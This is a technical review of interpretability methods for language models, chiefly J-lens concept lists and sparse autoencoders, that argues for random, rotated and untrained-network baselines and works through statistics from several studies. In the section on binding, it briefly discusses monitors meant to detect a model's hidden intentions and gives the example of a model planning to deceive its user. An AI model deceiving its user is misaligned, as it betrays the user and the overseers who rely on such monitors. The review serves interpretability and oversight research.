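*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an occupancy of about 25 active J-lens vectors. Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors counted before adding another would help less than adding another random direction. The figure of 25 is a median over positions in the middle layers, and occupancy varies between contexts. It is near zero through the first third of the layers. The 10% limit on the variance explained beyond the random set comes from five of the middle layers, with $K$ set to each layer's median occupancy.

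How hard this control is to beat depends on how the random directions are distributed. The passage that defines occupancy specifies only a set of random directions of the same size, which gives the number of vectors but not their distribution. "Random" without qualification suggests independent, uniform directions. The paper uses more demanding controls for other claims. It compares attention heads on a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, and it compares the directions of a learned dictionary with a covariance-matched baseline.

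Random dictionary vectors with the same covariance as the activations would probably have changed the numbers a great deal. For such vectors, the formula above holds approximately with $d$ replaced by the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 1,000 effective dimensions out of 4,096, the chance share for 25 vectors would rise from about 8% to about 26% after the correction for overlap. Korznikov and colleagues observed the same effect when they drew their fixed random vectors with the covariance of real activations. The variance explained rose from 43% to 57% at layer 12 and from 40% to 56% at layer 19.

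A J-lens dictionary that explained 10% more than uniform vectors could well explain less than covariance-matched ones. This would not contradict the paper's main conclusion about capacity, that most of the activation lies outside the J-space. But it would undermine reading 25 as the number of tokens active "above chance", because the count would depend on which baseline was used to define chance.

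The count also depends on the model's width. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the 25th random vector explains about 0.3% of the variance, so the count leaves out any J-lens vector that adds less than that. At 768 dimensions the threshold is about 1.6%. Two models with the same J-space content could therefore have different occupancies, and the wider model would tend to have the higher occupancy.

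Gurnee and colleagues warn that 25 active vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas, since several may jointly represent one. Their experiment with word lists supports this. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were among the top 25 J-lens tokens at any given comma, counting a word if it appeared at any middle layer. At a single layer, one or two were. For lists from one category, nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items, including words the model had not read yet. The researchers infer that the model represents the category with many related vectors.

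The near-zero occupancy in the early layers is harder to interpret. A dictionary confined to a small subspace soon runs out of new directions, while a random set keeps improving the fit with each added vector. The dictionary could therefore fit worse than the random set after a handful of vectors, even if activations had twice as much variance in that subspace as chance predicts. A rotated copy would be confined in the same way, so comparing the dictionary with it would help show whether the low occupancy comes from this confinement or from a poor match with the activations.

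One often-quoted figure lacks a random baseline. Gurnee and colleagues formed a vector for each of many concepts by asking the model to talk about the concept and subtracting the average over other concepts. The best 16 J-lens vectors accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of these vectors' variance. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 tokens, the best 16 vectors from a random dictionary would account for about 5.8%. At 12,288 dimensions they would account for only 1.9%. Sonnet 4.5's width is not public, so the 6 to 7% figure alone doesn't show whether the J-space holds more of a concept than a random dictionary would. The claim that this small part matters most for what the model reports rests on interventions, which need their own controls.

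The 10% is ambiguous in the same way. The paper's methods section describes it as the J-space's share of the total variance, but the section on capacity describes it as the excess over the random set. If the random set explains 8%, the J-space explains only 2% more than the random set under the first definition, but 18% of the total variance under the second.

A separate analysis in the paper uses the stricter control, covariance-matched random directions. It computes the excess kurtosis of each direction's J-lens scores for these and for about a million directions from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations as sparse sums of learned directions. This control answers part of the earlier objection that unequal vector lengths alone can produce high kurtosis. The analysis excludes learned directions that mainly push the model towards its next word. The share of the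 remaining directions that pass the kurtosis threshold rises where the middle layers begin and peaks at about 15%.

### What the network amplifies and copies

A dictionary that explains little variance can still affect a model's computation if later parts of the network respond strongly to its vectors. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by feeding single unit vectors into the next layer's feed-forward block and measuring the length of the output. They divided that length by the median for uniformly random directions to get a gain, so a typical random direction has a gain of 1. For 2,000 J-lens vectors per layer, the median gain was near 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again towards the end. The output directions of individual neurons in the preceding layer had gains near 1 throughout.

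A tenfold ratio is large, but uniformly random directions are an easy baseline to beat here. A J-lens vector is $J_\ell^\top u_t$, and multiplying by $J_\ell^\top$ pushes *any* vector towards directions that later layers respond to. In the earlier example, five of 1,024 gains were 10 and the rest were 1. A uniformly random vector has about 0.5% of its squared length in the five amplified directions. Multiplying it by $J_\ell^\top$ raises that share to 33%, even though the vector was not derived from a token.

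The missing control is $J_\ell^\top g$, where $g$ is a random vector with the same covariance as the unembedding rows. If these vectors also had a gain of 10, the result would still show that the averaged Jacobian finds directions that the next block amplifies, but not that directions for words are special among them. A rotated copy of the J-lens vectors can't test this, because the rotation destroys their alignment with both the Jacobian and the words.

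The autoencoder learned its directions from activations without using the Jacobian, so their gains provide some evidence that the effect isn't only a product of how the J-lens vectors are made. The directions with the highest J-lens kurtosis had the highest gains, which in some layers exceeded those of the J-lens vectors, while gains for the half with the lowest kurtosis stayed near 1. However, the kurtosis used to group the directions does depend on the Jacobian. The result was less striking when Gurnee and colleagues matched each neuron with the closest direction in a pool made up half of J-lens vectors and half of other neurons' directions. The J-lens half supplied 60 to 65% of the matches in the middle layers, compared with 50% expected by chance and roughly 15% in earlier layers.

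For attention heads, the paper does compare the dictionary with a rotated copy. A head multiplies a vector at one position by a matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the result at another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on gain and label preservation. Gain is the average length of $W_{OV}v$ over the dictionary, relative to random directions. Label preservation measures whether the head's output for $v_i$ is closer to $v_i$ than to the other entries. For each $v_i$, they ranked the cosines between the output and all entries, then averaged the reciprocal rank of the correct entry and compared the result with the same number for random directions. A head that copies everything indiscriminately gets zero for label preservation.

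They then ranked the heads on both measures, scored each head by the worse of its two ranks, and kept the best 1% of heads in the middle layers. They repeated this selection for every comparison set, which included the J-lens vectors after one fixed random rotation, three groups of learned directions, and the output directions of neurons. This is a good design because the rotated dictionary is also tested on heads selected for it. If they had tested it only on the heads selected for the real dictionary, part of the real dictionary's advantage would have come from the selection.

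The heads chosen for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those chosen for any comparison set. Rotation keeps the angles between vectors, which matters especially for label preservation. Near-duplicates make it hard for any head to rank the correct entry first, and the rotated copy has exactly as many near-duplicates as the original. One rotation is too few for a $p$-value, but each score averages over many vectors, so a second rotation would probably give a similar result.

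The comparison with the rotated copy therefore shows that the heads respond to the directions of the J-lens vectors, and not only to the dictionary's shape. It doesn't settle whether they respond to individual words or to a region of the space that the vectors share. The selected heads are concentrated in the first half of the middle layers, where the J-lens vectors occupy the fewest dimensions and, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, one head can carry a larger share of them. Testing vectors of the form $J_\ell^\top g$ would help to decide between the two explanations, because these vectors would lie in much the same region. Label preservation would also be the same if every token were given a different label.

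### Who did what to whom

A list with *doctor*, *lawyer* and *treat* fits both "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The lawyer treated the doctor". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout with *spider*, *legs* and *eight* shows which concepts are present but not how they relate. Connecting each participant with its role is called binding. *A Bag of Concepts* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space contains binding in three open models, with a random subspace as the control.

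They wrote 2,400 sentences in families of four. Within a family the same person was the one acting or the one acted upon, and came first or second in the sentence, so that word order could not give the role away. The sentences used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and several constructions, including the passive. At about three quarters of the models' depth, the researchers took each activation and split it into the part that 16 J-lens vectors could rebuild and the remainder. They trained a linear probe to predict the role from each part, from the whole activation, and from its projection onto 16 random perpendicular directions. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the last token of the sentence, where guessing would give 0.5:

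| What the probe could use | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder after removing the J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 16 random directions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The second row is the most informative. Removing the J-space part barely lowers the score, so the role is available elsewhere in the activation. It seems to be spread so widely that 16 random directions pick up a little of it. The J-space part does slightly worse than the random directions in every model, though the gap is only 0.016 in the two Gemma models. The standard error would be about 0.01 if all 2,400 sentences were independent, but sentences in the same family aren't, so it is probably larger.

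Dawlah and colleagues chose 16 random directions so that both sources would have the same rank, but the ranks match only within a single sentence. They drew the random directions once and used them for every sentence, so the probe always received the same 16 coordinates. The solver picked the best 16 J-lens vectors for each sentence, so over the whole data set the J-space part can span far more than 16 dimensions, which gives a probe more opportunities to overfit.

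Overfitting seems to have affected some of the results. When the researchers trained on two pairs of people and tested on the third, at the token for the person in question, the random directions scored 0.713 on Qwen and the whole activation scored 0.594. A projection can't contain information that the whole activation lacks, so the probe must have fit the whole activation poorly. (At the last token, accuracy on the held-out pair fell below 0.5 for the J-space, its remainder and the whole activation, which the researchers attribute to the probing setup.) They tried other probes and varied the penalty that limits overfitting. The best penalty raised the J-space's accuracy to 0.645, still below the random directions' 0.678 to 0.724.

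A rotated J-lens dictionary would be a better control than fixed random directions because the same solver would choose a new set of 16 rotated vectors for each sentence. If the role disappeared from that decomposition as well, the loss would come from describing each activation with so few vectors, which change between sentences, and the J-space would be no worse than any other dictionary of its size. We would have evidence that the J-lens vectors in particular leave out the role only if the rotated dictionary retained it.

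The order of the prompt may also have put the J-space at a disadvantage. The question about who did what came after the sentence, and a transformer's activations at one position can't depend on later text, so the question couldn't affect the activations that the probes read. In the Gurnee et al. experiment described earlier, *adjective* appeared in the lists only when a question before the passage asked for the part of speech. Putting the question first would be a stronger test.

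Even taken at face value, these results don't count against the concept lists. A list with *doctor* and *lawyer* is correct for both sentences, but a probe for roles doesn't measure that. The highest-ranked J-lens tokens were partly sensible, though less so than one might hope. On the larger Gemma model, they mixed tokenizer noise with *sentence*, *noun*, *Passive* and *pronoun*, which reasonably describe a grammar exercise.

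The results count against reading a list as a statement. Dawlah and colleagues are concerned with monitors that would use the J-space to detect a model's hidden intentions. They give the example of a model that plans to deceive the user and a user who plans to deceive the model. *Deceive*, *plan* and *user* could appear in the list in both cases. A reader who concludes that the model is the deceiver has assumed who is deceiving whom, and so far there is no evidence that the J-space part could provide this information. Gemma-3-27B-IT may be the exception, because removing J-space directions at the person's token damaged its answers about roles.

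### Random versions of learned dictionaries

The J-lens dictionary comes from the model's derivatives and vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from activations, and researchers name the entries afterwards, usually by looking at the texts in which each one is active. The autoencoder has an encoder, which computes how active each entry is, and a decoder, which contains the dictionary vectors. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual evaluations can distinguish a learned dictionary from a largely random one. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest on 500 million tokens. In a third version, "soft-frozen", the dictionary vectors could move as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

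These are the results for one type of autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active entries per token:

| Version | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one entry | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Random decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
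| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The third column is the best argument for null baselines. The trained dictionary scored 0.721, where guessing would give 0.5, but a dictionary of random vectors scored 0.692, so training added about 0.03. Random vectors do this well because, among 73,728 entries, some will correlate with almost any concept. Entries from the soft-frozen version were also nearly as easy to describe as trained ones. Given only a short description of an entry, a language model predicted which texts would activate it with 88% accuracy for soft-frozen entries and 90% for trained ones.

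The table doesn't fully support the paper's summary that its baselines "match" trained autoencoders. The summary is based on comparing the trained version with whichever baseline did best on each measure, so the 0.69 for prediction and the 0.73 for editing come from different baselines. In the paper's tests over three training runs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for prediction and 20 of 30 for editing.

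The fully frozen versions are a cleaner null than the soft-frozen one, whose vectors can still learn a lot. A vector can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting point. In 2,304 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random vector has practically no chance of starting within the permitted range of a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough to make an entry readable and useful. Even with the minimum cosine raised to 0.95, the soft-frozen version explained 0.691 of the variance, compared with 0.430 for a frozen uniform decoder.

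Their experiment with artificial data shows that an autoencoder can fit activations well while missing the true directions. They created 3,200 true directions in 100 dimensions, generated activations with about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Three types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type recovered 99.9%, though this advantage did not carry over to real activations. The researchers say most people would consider 67% reasonably strong. With the correction for overlap, the formula for random dictionaries gives about 64% for these settings, so a random control would have revealed the problem before anybody looked for the true directions.

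Korznikov and colleagues present this as criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders. The J-lens dictionary avoids one of the problems because each vector is named after its token before anyone sees an activation. A labeler names an autoencoder's entry from the texts that happen to activate it, and can often find something that fifteen such texts share.

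## Running the same projection on untrained and partly randomised models

Baselines with random directions or rotated dictionaries still use the trained network, so they can't show whether training made the lists readable. Testing that requires a second network of the same design with some or all of its weights randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced this control for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. For a linear function $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient-based map is the pair of weights, so changing the weights changes the map. They argued that a map is useful for debugging a network only if it depends on the network's weights. To test this dependence, they re-initialised the weights all at once, cumulatively layer by layer, and one layer at a time with the rest kept fixed. A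 later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), reports that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not depend on the model's parameters, although both methods had done well on other measures.

### Which weights to randomise

With a language model, there are more choices of what to randomise, because its word vectors are weights too. In the table, "embeddings" means the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, and "blocks" means the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer.

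| What is random | What stays trained | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, drawn afresh | Nothing | Everything training did, including giving related words related vectors |
| All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Only the scale of each weight matrix | The same, without differences in scale |
| The blocks | Embeddings, unembedding and final normalisation | What the blocks learned to compute |
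| The embeddings | Blocks, unembedding and final normalisation | Whether the lists depend on the blocks recognising the input words |
| The first checkpoint ("step 0") | Nothing | Everything training did, measured from this model's own starting point |

Randomising all of a model's weights gives a weak baseline for coherence. The token vectors then all come from the same distribution, so if neither *whale* nor *invoice* occurs in the prompt, *whale* is no more likely than *invoice* to appear on a list with *shark*. Apart from the prompt's own tokens, the model's logit-lens lists are as incoherent as lists after a full label shuffle, and almost any trained model will produce more coherent ones. A fully random model is a more useful baseline for measurements that don't depend on token names, such as kurtosis or how long one token stays at the top across positions.

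Randomising only the blocks gives a stricter baseline, because the vectors of related words stay related. The final normalisation should also stay trained. In GPT-2 it raises the scores of common tokens by a fixed amount, and resetting it would remove that increase from the null lists but not from the real ones.

With random embeddings, the trained blocks receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. The network can still detect repeated tokens if each token keeps one random vector, but not if every occurrence gets a new one. In that case, any coherent list must come from something the trained blocks produce regardless of input. If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, the researcher has to keep a trained copy for the readout, because a random readout would make the lists arbitrary.

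The scale of the random weights also matters, because trained weights can be much larger or smaller than initial ones, which changes how much each block adds to the residual stream. Drawing new weights with the trained mean and variance matches the overall scale. Shuffling the trained weights within a layer, another option that the review mentions, also preserves the extreme values.

Each random network counts as one null run, no matter how many prompts the researcher puts through it. Using the J-lens also requires fitting a separate Jacobian for each network.

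### How the input token leaks through

A residual network with random blocks has learned no computation, but its lists can still be about the right subject. The residual stream starts as the current token's embedding $e$, and each block adds to it:

$$h_\ell = e + b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_n$$

If the additions point in unrelated directions and each is $r$ times as long as $e$, the cosine between the stream and the embedding is

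$$\cos(h_\ell, e) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + n r^2}}$$

Take a model with 1,024 dimensions and twelve layers. Attention and feed-forward blocks together make 24 additions. Suppose that the model has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix for input and output, and that all rows have equal length. An unrelated token's cosine with the stream has a standard deviation of 1/32, so multiplying the cosine above by 32 gives the current token's score in standard deviations:

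| Length of each addition, relative to the embedding | Cosine with the embedding after 24 additions | Score of the current token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 12.1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 3.2 |

The best of 50,000 unrelated tokens scores about 4.2, so the current token leads the list in the first two cases and ranks around thirtieth in the third. If the embeddings are trained, tokens with similar embeddings also rank high. When the additions have the same norm as the embedding, a token whose row has a cosine of 0.6 with the current token's row scores 3.8 on average and makes the top ten more than half the time. The projection then lists related words about the text even though the blocks have random weights.

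Earlier tokens are much less visible in the lens's output. Attention copies information from them but passes it through random matrices first, so the lens can't decode it into the original words.

The position at which researchers read the J-lens tokens therefore matters a great deal. In the Anthropic paper's list of animals, the tokens after "shark" included *whale*, *fish* and *ocean*. A network with tied, trained embeddings and random blocks could plausibly return much the same tokens at *shark* itself, but at the comma that follows, it would mostly return punctuation.

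Untied embeddings, with separate matrices for input and output, produce a different kind of leak. At step 0 the two matrices are unrelated, so the projection doesn't favour the current token. Each token produces much the same list of arbitrary words wherever it occurs, as long as its embedding dominates the stream. After training, the two matrices are related, but a token's output row need not resemble its input vector. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, the direct path from input to output may favour words that often follow, such as *Obama* after *Barack*. With random blocks, such a list could be mistaken for a prediction computed by the blocks. Researchers can check for this by projecting the input embeddings straight onto the vocabulary, without running any blocks.

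No published test of concept lists seems to treat tied and untied models separately. Until one does, a result from GPT-2, which ties its embeddings, shouldn't be assumed to hold for an untied model such as Pythia.

Subtracting each token's average activation before projecting removes most of the leak. The researcher computes this average at a given layer, over many texts in which that token is the current one. The subtraction cancels the embedding exactly in a model with random blocks. If the blocks are trained, it also removes anything the model always associates with the token, so it may discard some real concepts.

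Another remedy is to end paired prompts with the same word. The prompts about webs and honey from the context shuffle, for example, can both end in "is". A random-block network should then give nearly the same list for both, led by *is* in a tied model, while a lens that recovers the intermediate concept should give different lists.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the original test also depended on the choice of inputs. The researchers built images that each contained two objects, and trained one network to name the first object and another to name the second. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these images, as its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and clearly differed from those of a random network. A projection that fails on prompts the model can answer by copying the input may likewise pass on prompts that require computation.

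### Sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers

The largest comparison of this kind used sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained separate autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

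- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a normal distribution with the trained mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices kept
- the model at step 0
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh noise in place of the embedding at every token

Each autoencoder had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions, used 32 entries per token, and was trained on 100 million tokens of text. Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen entries per autoencoder, based on examples that activated them. It was then given text with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the entry was active on those tokens. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the chance that Llama rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

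| Measure | Trained model | Randomised models | Fresh-noise control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler's AUROC | Well above guessing | Close to the trained model, overlapping it at 6.9 billion parameters | Near 0.5 |
| Quality of reconstruction | Good | Similar | Often far worse |
| Variety of tokens that activate an entry | Grows with depth | Low at every depth | High at every depth |

The randomised models came closer to the trained one as size increased. At 70 million parameters, their AUROC was still relatively low. This fits the finding of Bricken and colleagues (2023), cited by Heap and colleagues, that such scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The step 0 model resembled the trained model less than the redrawn versions did, probably because the redrawn weights matched the trained weights in scale.

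With 100 entries per autoencoder, "overlapping" scores could still differ slightly. The paper prints the scores of sixteen entries from the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, which have a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that is typical, a true difference of 0.03 between two versions at one layer would be hard to detect.

Descriptions fail in the control, which has trained blocks but no consistent vector for any token, whereas random blocks with consistent token vectors are enough to produce good descriptions. This score evidently depends on the same token producing a similar vector each time.

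The examples support this, with entries that respond to a token regardless of its meaning in context. At step 0, one entry in layer 12 was active on "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training devices or Asics shoes. In a network with every weight redrawn, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

Heap and colleagues measured this specificity directly. They took the examples that activated an entry most, added up its activation on each distinct token, and converted the totals into shares $p_i$. The entropy of these shares,

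$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

is zero if the entry is active on one token only and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. In the trained model it rose with depth. In the randomised models it stayed low, and the entries with higher entropy generally had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had entries that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. One in layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.90, was active on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman.

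AUROC can even put a trained model at a disadvantage, because it gives simple entries higher scores. Two entries sampled from the trained model's first layer, each active on very few tokens, scored 0.96 and 0.97. Two from layer 28, with much higher entropy, scored 0.71 and 0.63. A network that learns more abstract features could therefore score lower than one that only passes its input along.

The researchers offer two explanations for structure in the random networks. Both are based on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions because only a few are active at once. The first is that the input already has this structure and random layers preserve it. If the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a long list of mostly inactive features and $D$ packs them into fewer dimensions, then multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which keeps the same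 features and changes only their directions.

The second explanation is that random networks create some of this structure themselves. When the researchers passed artificial data through a small random network, its outputs had a fairly sparse description even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. GloVe word vectors, which are learned from text, also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through such a network. The researchers leave open which explanation accounts for more of the effect in transformers.

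The finding is a reason for caution about concept lists, but the AUROCs don't carry over to them, because an autoencoder adapts to whatever network it trains on, while a projection uses fixed directions. The entropy measure does have a counterpart. One can measure how much the top-ten lists for a word that occurs in many contexts, such as "bank", overlap from one context to the next. A random-block network should give highly similar lists each time. If the trained model does too, its lists describe the word rather than what the model has computed about the text.

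### Crossing trained and random lenses with trained and random activations

The J-lens has two ingredients that depend on training, apart from the vocabulary. The Jacobian comes from the layers after the readout, and the activation comes from the layers before it. Randomising the blocks changes both at once, so a single comparison can't show which of them made the lists readable. A two-by-two design separates them:

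| | Activations from the trained model | Activations from the random-block model |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian fitted on the trained model | The ordinary J-lens list | What the trained lens produces when the earlier blocks have learned nothing |
| Jacobian fitted on the random-block model | What the vocabulary can reveal about real activations without a trained lens | The leaked input token, with no learned computation before or after the readout |

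All four cells should use the same trained unembedding and final normalisation, the same prompts, and the same procedure for fitting the lens.

If the lists in the upper right are still coherent after the researcher removes the leaked token, that would suggest the coherence comes from the lens or vocabulary. The lower left should resemble the logit lens, because the Jacobian of small random blocks is close to the identity matrix. If the lower left does as well as the ordinary J-lens, fitting the trained Jacobian was unnecessary. The lower right measures the leak.

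Suppose that pass@10, the share of intermediate concepts that reach the top ten, is 0.60 in the upper left, 0.45 in the lower left and 0.05 in both cells on the right. Most of the 0.60 then comes from the trained activations without the J-lens, and the trained Jacobian adds 0.15. With random activations, the trained Jacobian adds nothing. A paper that compared only the 0.60 with the 0.05 in the lower right would suggest that the lens adds 0.55.

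A low score in a mixed cell is weaker evidence than a high one. Two networks can store the same information in different coordinates, and a lens fitted on one may fail on the other for that reason alone. Keeping the trained embeddings in both networks helps, since the streams then start from the same vectors, but the coordinates can still diverge with depth.

### Agreement between the J-spaces of different models

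No published study seems to have filled in all four cells for concept lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* comes closest, but it compares whole dictionaries. The researchers asked whether different language models arrange the same words in the same shape. They took 1,456 words in 23 models from five families, computed each word's J-lens vector, and subtracted the average vector. For each model, this gave a table $K$ of the cosines between every pair of words. They compared tables from different families with centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

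$$\text{CKA}(K, K') = \frac{\sum_{s,t} K_c[s,t]\, K'_c[s,t]}{\|K_c\|\,\|K'_c\|}$$

where $K_c$ is the table after removing its row and column averages. CKA works like a correlation between the tables. If both models place *dog* near *puppy* and far from *carburetor*, the score rises.

The plain formula scores unrelated tables far too high, because every word has a cosine of 1 with itself in both tables. Two sets of 1,456 unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.74. The researchers used the debiased version, in which unrelated tables score zero on average and proportional ones score 1. Shuffling the word labels gave a score of 0.002.

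They also computed a weighted version, which measures how the lens scores of two words rise and fall together over real text. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the model's activations, the products $v_s^\top \Sigma\, v_t$ replace the plain inner products of the J-lens vectors. These are the average agreements at 87% of the models' depth:

| Matrix used in the lens | Plain cosines | Weighted by real activations |
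|---|---|---|
| Jacobian of the trained model | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Identity, which leaves the unembedding rows unchanged | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Jacobian of random blocks | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The values in the last row are far above the 0.002 obtained with shuffling, although the random blocks contain nothing learned, so the agreement must come from what the control left trained. In the first column, that is the output layer, as the paper points out. In the second, it also includes the trained activations. If each model's table were the sum of a common part and a part specific to that model, in fixed proportions, CKA would equal the common part's share of the squared size. A CKA of 0.54 would then mean that more than half of the structure is common without any trained Jacobian.

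The paper attributes the leftover agreement to skip connections, the additive paths that let the unembedding rows pass through random blocks almost unchanged. Much of the agreement would probably remain without those paths, because multiplying two vectors by the same large random matrix typically changes the cosine between them by only about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Random blocks can therefore move every word's vector and still keep *dog* near *puppy*.

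Part of the difference between 0.91 and 0.54 may come from mismatched coordinates rather than from the trained Jacobian. The weighting uses the trained model's activations in every row, but a Jacobian from random blocks was never fitted to them. The weighting raises agreement for the trained Jacobian and lowers it for the other two, which is the pattern a mismatch would produce. The plain cosines avoid this problem, and the difference there is 0.21.

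The weighted figures of 0.91 and 0.54 fill the left-hand column of the two-by-two design. The paper reports that agreement also collapses when random blocks replace the trained states, but gives no figure for that case.

Another analysis gives better evidence that the trained layers contribute. The researchers removed from each J-space table whatever the same model's unembedding table could predict. The remainders still agreed across families, at 0.40 in the early blocks and 0.54 in the late ones (matching the other 0.54 by coincidence). Shared text statistics explain little of the agreement, at least for the plain cosines. After the researchers removed what word co-occurrence and GloVe vectors could predict, the agreement fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. They don't report this correction for the weighted agreement of 0.91, where it matters more because words that occur in similar texts will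 tend to have scores that move together.

Early layers look quite different. At the first block, agreement between the trained J-spaces was only 0.50, lower than for the unembedding rows alone, so pulling the vocabulary back through the whole trained network made the models less alike. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the J-lens lists in roughly the first third of Claude's layers as noisy and largely uninterpretable. A random-block network might well give more readable lists at that depth, because its lens would still return the input token.

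The random-block control also changed the paper's conclusions about some vision models. The researchers tested 14 image networks trained without labels, with a linear classifier trained on top, and measured how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours the networks shared with language models. On a scale where chance is zero, the J-spaces scored 0.140, compared with 0.014 for shuffled labels. But when the researchers re-initialised the blocks and refitted the classifier, the score rose to 0.174. With the label shuffle as the only control, the agreement would have seemed to come from the blocks' training.

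Encoders that learn to match images with captions gave a similar result. A trained text network supplied each word's readout vector. With these vectors, random image networks agreed with one another at 0.40 to 0.77, and trained ones at 0.41 to 0.64. The paper concludes that the agreement comes from the text side.

All these figures compare how a dictionary is arranged, not the lists it produces for a prompt. Giving the words the same wrong names in every model would leave the agreement at 0.91.

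### Early checkpoints

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows that training mattered, but not when the structure appeared. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge that they don't know when the J-space appears. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of J-lens word lists on an untrained model or an early checkpoint.

The closest resource is *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of files on Hugging Face that covers 24 checkpoints of an open model. Its author knew of no other J-lenses across training. For each checkpoint, the files contain the products of 32 fixed random directions with the transposed Jacobian at layer 20. These products can show how much the Jacobian changes and roughly how close it is to the identity, but 32 numbers are far too few to locate a vector in 4,096 dimensions, so they can't produce word lists. The files include full Jacobians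 only for the final model.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) tracks a different, probe-based measure of workspace-like behaviour through the training of two Pythia models. In the 410-million-parameter model, a change-detection algorithm found an abrupt change at step 256, where the average index rose from about 40 to 66. It found none in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, whose index stayed near zero in the long run. The smaller model already scored roughly 40 to 55 before training, higher than the larger model scored after training. Without the step-0 value, a score of 50 in a trained model could have looked like evidence of a learned workspace.

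A study of how concept lists change during training could use Pythia, whose step-0 weights are public. At each checkpoint, the researcher would fit a new lens and run the prompts with known intermediate concepts, then repeat both steps after randomising the blocks but keeping that checkpoint's embeddings. If the curve for the randomised models rises across checkpoints, the vocabulary is becoming more organised. Only a growing gap between the two curves would show that the blocks have learned something the lens can read. The researcher should also record whether the model answers each prompt correctly, because a checkpoint that gives the wrong number of legs for a spider may not represent the intermediate concept *spider* at all.

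## Measuring how often human and automated readers see concepts in noise

Most claims about concept lists depend on a person or, increasingly, another language model reading the words and deciding what they have in common. Both kinds of reader are prone to pareidolia, seeing a meaningful pattern where there is none. The false-alarm rate measures this tendency as the share of null lists in which a reader reports a concept.

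### How unrelated words acquire a theme

In the earlier label-shuffle example, every word belonged to exactly one of 100 topics, and at least three of ten random words shared a topic about 1% of the time. Real words have more associations than that. *Bank* goes with money, rivers, blood donation and turning aircraft. Suppose there are 200 themes and each covers 3% of the vocabulary, so that an average word belongs to six. For any one theme, the chance that it fits at least three of ten random words is

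$$1 - \sum_{j=0}^{2} \binom{10}{j}\,0.03^{\,j}\,0.97^{\,10-j} \approx 0.0028$$

If a reader names a theme before seeing a random list, three or more of the words will fit it by chance in about one in 360 lists. A reader who sees the list first can choose from 200 themes, and if the themes overlap at random, at least one of them will fit three or more words in about 42% of lists.

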